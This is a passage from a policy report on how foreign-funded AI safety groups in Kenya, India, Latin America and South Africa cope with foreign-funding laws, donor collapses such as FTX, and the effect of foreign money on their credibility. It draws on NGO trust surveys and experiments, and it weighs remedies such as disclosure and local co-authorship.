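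Parties, candidates, legislators, judges, government employees and news publishers may not accept foreign contributions. Officials also need permission to accept foreign hospitality on trips abroad. A group with foreign funds should therefore not offer an official a speaker's fee, and if it wants to bring an official to a workshop in London, it should start the paperwork early.

In 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of political work, so that the rules on organisations that use strikes and blockades cover only those with a link to active or party politics. Under that ruling, ordinary advocacy should be safe. But the ministry can suspend an organisation's registration during an inquiry, and can cancel it if the organisation breaks the Act's conditions or if cancellation is in the public interest. An organisation that loses its registration cannot reapply for three years.

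The Centre for Policy Research, one of Delhi's best-known think tanks, lost its registration in January 2024. By its own account, the ministry's reasons included treating policy reports on its website as current affairs programming, which foreign money may not pay for. The centre objected that this challenged the basis of a think tank's work. A group that publishes quick commentary on AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a server, may face the same risk. Longer research papers are probably safer, though the centre's reports were research too.

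### Kenya: room for advocacy

Kenya's Public Benefit Organizations Act came into force in May 2024, 11 years after parliament passed it, and replaced a 1990 law on non-governmental organisations. The new act created a regulator and gave existing organisations a year to move to the new register. Registered organisations report to the regulator on their activities and finances, and the regulator can suspend or cancel a registration.

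The Act is the most favourable of the four to policy work. Its definition of public benefit includes lobbying and advocacy on issues of general public interest, so a group working on frontier AI risks could openly lobby for a safety institute or a reporting rule, but it could not campaign for a senator who supported either measure.

The Act sets no limit on foreign money. In 2013 the government proposed capping it at 15 per cent of an organisation's funds, but parliament rejected the change. The cap would have stopped most of the groups in the grants table, and many health charities, from working in Kenya. A group in Nairobi that pays its fellows through an American sponsor may not be registered in Kenya. It should find out whether it needs to register before it asks a ministry for a seat on a committee, because the ministry's lawyers may well check.

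### Peru and El Salvador: approval and a tax

Peru's law changed the powers of the government agency that oversees international aid. Organisations with foreign funding must register with the agency and get its approval before they carry out a project. Using the money to advise on or pay for legal action against the Peruvian state, in Peru or abroad, is a very serious offence. The maximum fine is over $700,000, and the agency can cancel an organisation's registration.

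This would affect a responsible-AI institute more than a frontier-risk group, because challenging a faulty welfare algorithm in court is ordinary work for a digital rights organisation. Few people would expect to sue a ministry over misaligned AI. Prior approval would affect both kinds of group. A group that wanted to respond within days to an incident like the Medicare breach might find that its approved project did not cover the work. It could reduce this risk by describing its activities broadly in the application and including "responding to AI incidents".

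El Salvador's law requires people and organisations that act for a foreign funder, or with its money, to register as foreign agents, and it taxes the payments they receive at 30 per cent. The tax on a $77,000 grant, the size of AI Safety Argentina's, would be $23,100. The government can grant exemptions. Fines run from $100,000 to $250,000. The law's wording about order and stability gives officials so much discretion that no group can be sure its policy work is safe. Cristosal, a human rights organisation, moved its staff out of the country in July 2025, after the government arrested one of its leading lawyers.

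None of the groups in the grants table is based in Peru or El Salvador. Argentina and Brazil, where most of the region's AI safety work takes place, are not known to have a comparable law. But the Observatorio works across Spanish-speaking countries, and it would need to check each country's rules before paying a local partner there.

### When a donor disappears

A group can obey all these laws and still lose its funding within a week, as some effective altruists did when FTX collapsed. FTX had funded them mainly through its Future Fund, whose staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

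There is no known public list of the outreach that effective altruists cancelled in Latin America, so it is hard to say how much AI safety work the region lost. Most of the programmes in the grants table started after the collapse, which may have delayed them or made them start smaller.

Some groups that had received FTX money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can reclaim recent payments. Effective Ventures, a charity that sponsored several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million and later asked its projects to move elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists Effective Ventures as the recipient of money for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service. A project could therefore be in trouble because its sponsor had taken FTX money, even if the project itself had not.

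Latin America still depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, which recommended all six of the region's grants in the table. The Observatorio has some protection because it has another donor, Longview Philanthropy, which it reported on Manifund had supported its work on the EU's code of practice. The region's national science councils fund AI research generally, but the Brazilian researcher found no funding lines for AI safety there. The large regional contributions, from the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business, went to the LatamGPT language model.

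Aid agencies are a steadier source of money than cryptocurrency exchanges, but they also cut budgets. In 2025 the British government, one of the two funders of the Global Center's largest projects, announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. Income from other funders and commissioned work would offset part of a cut to the Center's funding, but probably would not replace the money for the African safety hub.

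AI Safety South Africa has the most varied funding of the frontier-risk groups in the table, with four donors, including a government body. Even so, the Cooperative AI Foundation's pledge of $100,000 depended on the group raising another $35,000, although the group expected the foundation to waive that condition. If the foundation had enforced it and one small donor had pulled out, the fellowship could have lost both sums. A group that accepts a matching condition should ask for the deadline in writing and not promise stipends until the second donor has paid.

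## Keeping credibility with foreign money

A group can raise foreign money lawfully, account for every grant and still lose trust at home. How much this matters depends on who stops trusting it. An official needs competent advice that won't embarrass the minister. A legislator has to defend a proposal in public against its opponents. Rights organisations and other domestic civil society groups decide whether to sign joint letters with the AI safety group, and they notice who competes with them for grants and meetings. The public rarely deals with AI safety groups, but legislators think about how a story about one would look to voters.

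### How foreign money can cost trust

Donors have often chosen a group's topic before the group meets anyone in government. Most of the documented grants to frontier-risk groups paid for training and research on catastrophic risk. An official who wanted help with a faulty credit-scoring system may decide that the group came to deliver its donor's programme.

Foreign money can also make a group seem to speak for outsiders. *Foreign Agents?* (Efrat and Yair, 2024) lists the arguments governments use against non-governmental organisations: that nobody elected them, that they serve foreign interests and hide political aims, and that their staff earn high salaries, travel abroad and have lost touch with ordinary people. The argument about travel could hurt AI safety groups as much as the one about foreign interests. ILINA's alumni go on to fellowships in Britain, and it is easy to portray someone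 who flies to every summit as out of touch with their own country.

Opponents can use a group's link to a foreign donor against it even if nobody minded the link before. *Muddying the Waters*, by Chow and Levin, reports survey experiments in the United States and Canada in which credible accusations of foreign interference reduced public support for protest groups. A Brazilian senator who disliked a clause on frontier models could ask why an American foundation wanted Brazil to adopt it, instead of arguing about computing thresholds.

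Staff may also start working to the donor's measures of success. Denis Foretia argued in a keynote, summarised by On Think Tanks (2026), that publications, media mentions and conferences can satisfy an international donor without changing policy or earning local legitimacy. The Global Center on AI Governance, for example, counts its speaking engagements and publications. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) similarly criticises institutions that fund AI in poorer countries for asking grantees to commit to responsible AI without requiring independent evaluation of their systems. Other campaigners are probably the first to notice when a group is working for its donor's report, because they see who comes to the launch and who stays through a long budget fight.

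### Surveys of human rights groups

There appears to be no study of how any of these audiences sees AI safety groups. The closest evidence concerns human rights organisations, which are better known and more often in open conflict with governments. It gives a rough idea of how much foreign money matters, but the effect on a small group of AI researchers could be larger or smaller.

For *Who trusts local human rights organizations?* (2015), the political scientists James Ron and David Crow interviewed 233 human rights workers from 60 countries, then polled 2,400 people in Mexico, 1,699 in Colombia, 1,680 in India and 1,100 in Morocco. People trusted local rights groups more if they were familiar with the groups and their ideas, and if they distrusted the state. Ron and Crow found no consistent, strong support for the common belief that foreign funding affects trust.

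Ron, Pandya and Crow (2016) added Nigeria, for a total of 6,180 respondents across India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria. Outside Mexico, the samples came from large cities and some rural areas, so the Indian results describe the Mumbai region and the Nigerian results describe Lagos (Ron 2025, *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold*). Respondents in all four countries generally thought well of human rights and trusted local rights groups, though they trusted religious institutions more.

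Most of these groups relied on foreign money. OpenGlobalRights' *Universal values, foreign money* found that between 67 and 89 per cent of the rights organisations surveyed in each place received some. Among those willing to give figures, it typically made up more than half of the budget everywhere except Mumbai, where Indian law had long restricted it. Public trust in rights groups was moderate, ranging from 0.43 in Morocco to 0.59 in Mexico on a scale from 0 to 1.

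Pew Research Center (2017) interviewed 5,581 people face to face in Kenya, India, Indonesia and Mexico, and asked more directly whether rights groups mainly promote foreign interests or protect people in their own country. Strong majorities of Kenyans, Indonesians and Mexicans said the groups protect people in their own country. In India 43 per cent said so and about three in ten gave no opinion, which leaves roughly a quarter who thought the groups mainly promote foreign interests. Activists tend to expect less public support than these results show. Most of those Ron's team interviewed felt embattled, disliked or disregarded, according to openDemocracy's *Data-driven optimism for global rights activists*.

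These results are encouraging for a group in Nairobi, but they are old and are about rights groups in general. They do not show what happens when someone learns who funds a particular organisation.

### Experiments with funding labels

Experiments can show how a donor affects trust in an NGO, because the researchers tell people who the donor is. For Freedom House's *How is Civil Society Perceived Locally?* (2024), about 1,000 people in each of several countries compared pairs of invented NGOs and chose the more trustworthy one. The NGOs differed in funding source, age, mission and recent activity. The table shows how much trust NGOs lost with each of three kinds of funding, compared with money from the local community.

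| Source of funding | Brazil | South Africa | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | 26% less likely to be chosen | 28% | 8–9% |
| The country's own government | 16% | 17% | 8–9% |
| Large companies | 15% | 15% | No figure, but ahead of both governments |

The losses in Brazil and South Africa are large. Age mattered too, which puts frontier-risk groups at a disadvantage, since most are only a few years old. Brazilians were about 20 per cent more likely to choose a 20-year-old organisation than a one- or five-year-old one, and South Africans favoured the older organisation by a similar margin.

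These figures have limitations. Freedom House recruited people through mobile apps, so its respondents were younger and more urban than the population. Its test also concerned money from foreign governments, whereas private foundations fund most frontier-risk groups. Taken at face value, the results would be more worrying for the Global Center than for ILINA, because the Center's largest projects depend on British and Canadian public money.

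People may not care what kind of foreign donor funds an NGO, however. Efrat and Yair gave 2,613 Israelis a short text about NGOs that named Israeli citizens, foreign private donors, the American government or several European governments as the main source of funds. Foreign funding raised negative views of NGOs from 0.48 to 0.54 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the kind of foreign donor made no difference. Respondents' politics mattered about three times as much, since people on both the left and the right were much more negative about NGOs from the other side.

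The experiments and the polls probably differ because people rarely know who funds an NGO. Nearly 80 per cent of Freedom House's Brazilian respondents believed that the groups they had dealt with were funded by the community, and only one in four South Africans thought that such groups had international funding. If so, foreign money does little harm to a group's credibility until somebody points it out, and the main danger is that an opponent will do so at a bad moment.

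Freedom House also found that people in Brazil, South Africa and Colombia trusted groups that gave direct aid more than groups that met officials to inform policy. The difference was small in Brazil but 10 per cent in Colombia. An AI policy group may therefore lose a little public trust by doing the work that gets it access to a ministry.

### Officials and legislators

Evidence about officials is weaker, and much of it comes from think tanks describing their own treatment. The Institute for Security Studies' *Think tanks in Africa* says that political and security establishments in several countries often see think tanks as "agents of some hidden powers", even where they respect the think tanks' expertise. Foretia described how inconvenient findings can set off this suspicion, with officials often questioning a think tank's motives and funding rather than its evidence. A frontier-risk group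 that tells a minister his flagship AI project is unsafe should expect the same response.

In a survey reported in On Think Tanks' *Allies, obstacles, or audience?*, 71 per cent of African think tanks claimed to influence policy and 65 per cent claimed to be independent. Both figures are self-assessments, so they don't measure what ministries think.

For the Think Tank Initiative's *Policy community survey* (2019), the consultancy GlobeScan asked senior policy people in 20 countries in Africa, Latin America and South Asia what information they needed and how they saw think tanks. A funder could pay for a small version on AI, in which officials in Nairobi or Brasília say whether they would accept a briefing from a group with a given donor, which would be more useful than another public poll.

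For now, the best evidence of how foreign funding affects credibility is what governments have done. The British High Commission pays for the drafting of Kenya's AI policy and KICTANet runs it as lead implementing partner, so foreign money helped KICTANet get a role. ILINA has no known role in the process, but it has no known submission either, so there is no documented refusal to blame on its donors.

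Legislators have more reason to care about appearances, but no survey of their views on foreign-funded groups has turned up. Efrat and Yair asked the Israeli public about restrictions on NGOs, including a ban on attending parliamentary committee meetings. Support averaged 0.61 whether the money was foreign or local. This suggests a legislator would gain few votes by singling out foreign-funded groups, though support for restricting NGOs in general was uncomfortably high.

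Governments sometimes act against foreign-funded groups anyway. In 2009 Ethiopia barred groups working on human rights and democracy from taking more than 10 per cent of their funds from abroad. Ron recalls that the number of registered human rights groups had fallen from 125 to 12 or 13 by 2011. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro began his presidency in 2019 with an order to monitor NGOs and international organisations. So a group in Brasília could have good relations with every committee and still face a hostile executive after an election.

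### Governments and institutes with the same donors

Foreign governments and multinational companies provide most of the funding for AI research in Kenya, according to Thiga (2026) in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*. He names a British-Kenyan challenge fund, Google, Canada's International Development Research Centre and a foundation with Gates money. If foreign money alone disqualified a group from advising on AI, few organisations in Kenya could do so. Kenya's own National Research Fund opened a call in 2025 for proposals on AI in cultural heritage, which is little help to a group that wants to test models.

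Ministries depend on donors too. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed 20 countries and found that only a few had a dedicated multi-year AI budget. Most relied on donors or on general ICT money that officials could easily divert. Progress in countries still drafting a strategy, such as Namibia and Zimbabwe, often depended on donor partnerships or university consultations. Kenya is partly an exception, because its government has committed about $1.1 billion to its strategy, mainly for infrastructure. But UNESCO contributed to that strategy, and four staff of Germany's aid agency sat on the working group that wrote it.

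The same few institutions appear in many of these arrangements. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* estimates dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from roughly a dozen institutions that pay for projects directly or through governments. Responsible-AI institutes such as the Global Center are also in this position.

So a ministry official who dismissed ILINA only because its money is American might have to reject his own strategy on similar grounds. But an aid agency usually works under an agreement with the host government, which gives the ministry some say in what the money is for, while a philanthropist often needs no such agreement. And if nearly everyone depends on foreign donors, critics can reply that this is how an outside agenda spreads.

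*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) makes a broader version of that charge. Of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. LaForge argues that rich countries worry mainly about misuse, which he takes to include loss of human control, while poorer ones worry more about "missed use", the harm of going without the technology. Model licensing and heavy reporting requirements might suit Brussels but slow start-ups in Nairobi.

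This objection would remain even if a Kenyan bank funded ILINA's entire budget. The answer is a good argument for why the risk matters in Kenya and a proposal that would not slow anyone down, such as a reporting rule limited to AI agents on government networks.

### Whether the donor, the agenda or the dependence is the problem

Ties to effective altruism probably hurt a group's credibility more with other campaigners than with officials. Many officials have never heard of the movement, whereas rights researchers may know it through Gebru and Torres's criticism. The Brazilian researcher who wrote about cultural cannibalism thinks local institutions are reasonably wary of looking like appendages of somebody else's agenda when almost every safety programme has the same kind of American donor. That is one informed person's judgement, and no experiment has tested how people react to the label.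 But an opponent could easily find material to use. For example, the donor's site lists Abungu's grant as being for a fellowship on "effective altruism and longtermism".

Efrat and Yair's result on ideology may be most useful here. If their respondents are representative, people react more strongly to a group's goals than to where its money comes from. A Kenyan bank account will not reassure an official who disagrees with longtermism, and officials who share the group's worry about rogue agents may not ask who paid for travel.

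Company money raises a different problem. Freedom House's respondents in Brazil and South Africa penalised ordinary NGOs less for it than for foreign government money, but in AI policy a company may be paying for advice on rules that bind the company itself. The Global Center's Google-funded training for South Africa's data protection regulator is an example. None of the documented grants to frontier-risk groups comes directly from an AI developer, so these groups look better on this point than the best-connected institute, though a critic could note that the fortune behind Good Ventures came from Facebook.

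Reliance on one donor is the easiest charge to prove and the hardest to answer. The Institute for Security Studies concedes that a single funder may set the agenda of some organisations. Relying on one donor also leaves a group exposed if the funding stops. Ron argues that rights groups suffered in 2025, when the United States cut most foreign assistance, because they had grown used to comparatively easy money from abroad, not because of Western ideals. His team had found that the public was friendly to those ideals but was hardly ever asked to donate.

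Frontier-risk groups in Latin America are in much the same position with Coefficient Giving. Foreign money itself looks like a modest problem for them. Relying on a single foreign donor that also defines the subject is a bigger problem, because officials can reasonably ask whether the group would be free to reach a different conclusion.

### Remedies that groups have tried

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. AI Safety South Africa named its donors and the sums in its appeal on Manifund, and the Global Center names its funders without the amounts. Publishing the list prevents opponents from exposing it, but it also tells everyone that the group is foreign-funded, a label that greatly reduced trust in the invented NGOs in Brazil and South Africa. Governments know disclosure can have this effect. A 2016 Israeli law requires NGOs that get most of their money from foreign governments to say so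 in their publications and whenever they deal with officials, but it doesn't cover conservative groups with foreign private donors.

It is unclear whether a group does better to announce its donors early. Research on transparency has tended to look at donors, and officials may react differently. *Navigating Hostility* (Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss, 2025), for example, reports an experiment on donors' preferences about non-profits under legal pressure abroad. Still, a ministry that learns about a group's funding from a newspaper will feel misled, so a line about funding is probably worth including on the first page of a submission. The same line should disclose personal interests, which the Brookings brief failed to do for ILINA.

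Adding donors makes a group less dependent on any one of them. AI Safety South Africa has four, which protects its payroll if one leaves. This does less for its reputation, because all four fund AI safety. A small grant from a health foundation or a farmers' association would be better evidence that someone outside the field values the work, but it would also add reports and deadlines, and a group with three staff has limited time for them.

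A young group hosted by a university can use the name of an older institution. The Buenos Aires hub runs its scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, and if people there share South Africans' preference for old organisations, the university's age should help. The African Hub on AI Safety has a similar advantage at the University of Cape Town. But a hosted group can still have foreign funders, as the Cape Town hub does in Britain and Canada. A university host also does not guarantee that a programme will last, as the closure of the fellowship at ITAM in Mexico City showed.

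Groups often use local co-authors to counter the charge that they speak for outsiders. CASA and ILINA co-wrote the Brookings brief, and the African agenda paper had 25 authors from several institutions. This helps most when the co-authors can change the conclusions. They probably did in the African paper, which defines safety much more broadly than a frontier-risk group would have on its own. Co-authorship helps less if the same donor pays all the authors, or if a well-known professor only adds their name to a finished draft. Segun and colleagues want their proposed African safety institute to rely on "home-grown expertise" and be well resourced. If foreign donors supply the resources, the institute will have the same credibility problem as the researchers proposing it.

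Domestic money would answer the charge more directly, and the Global Center has some from South Africa's science department. Ordinary people might give too. In Mexico City and Bogotá, Ron and his colleagues paid people for a long interview, then let them confidentially give some of the cash to a local rights group that, unknown to them, was invented. People of all income levels gave, and they gave more if the description stressed that the group was effective or careful with money. OpenGlobalRights' *Ordinary people will pay for rights. We asked them* suggests that many small gifts could add up to a substantial amount.

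AI safety would be harder to sell to local donors than human rights. Local charity tends to go to food, schools and hospitals. Rights groups already struggle because research and lobbying seem remote, and model evaluations are even more remote. Some rights workers also told OpenGlobalRights that local politicians, companies and rich families want more control than distant donors do. OpenGlobalRights' *Local funding is not always the answer* warns that local funding can make a group's position worse under authoritarian governments. In Freedom House's experiment, money from a group's own government also reduced trust. A group that depends on a ministry for funding will find it awkward to criticise that ministry's AI system.

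Some NGOs refuse money that would damage them. *Geopolitical Earmarking*, a 2026 conference paper on LGBTQ+ organisations, describes how they treat similar sums differently depending on the donor's reputation when accepting one might signal a political alignment or threaten their legitimacy. No AI safety group is known to have publicly turned down a grant because the donor had set the topic. This is unsurprising because a group that needs to pay stipends soon has little bargaining power, and a refusal would usually stay private.

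Asking for general support is a less drastic step than refusing foreign money. AI Safety South Africa has had a general support grant from Open Philanthropy, which should leave it freer to choose its subjects than a grant for a named project would. Open Philanthropy still chose the group because of what it works on. A group that wants to show independence could ask a ministry which AI problem it most needs help with before writing its next application, and budget for work on that problem alongside the donor's priorities.
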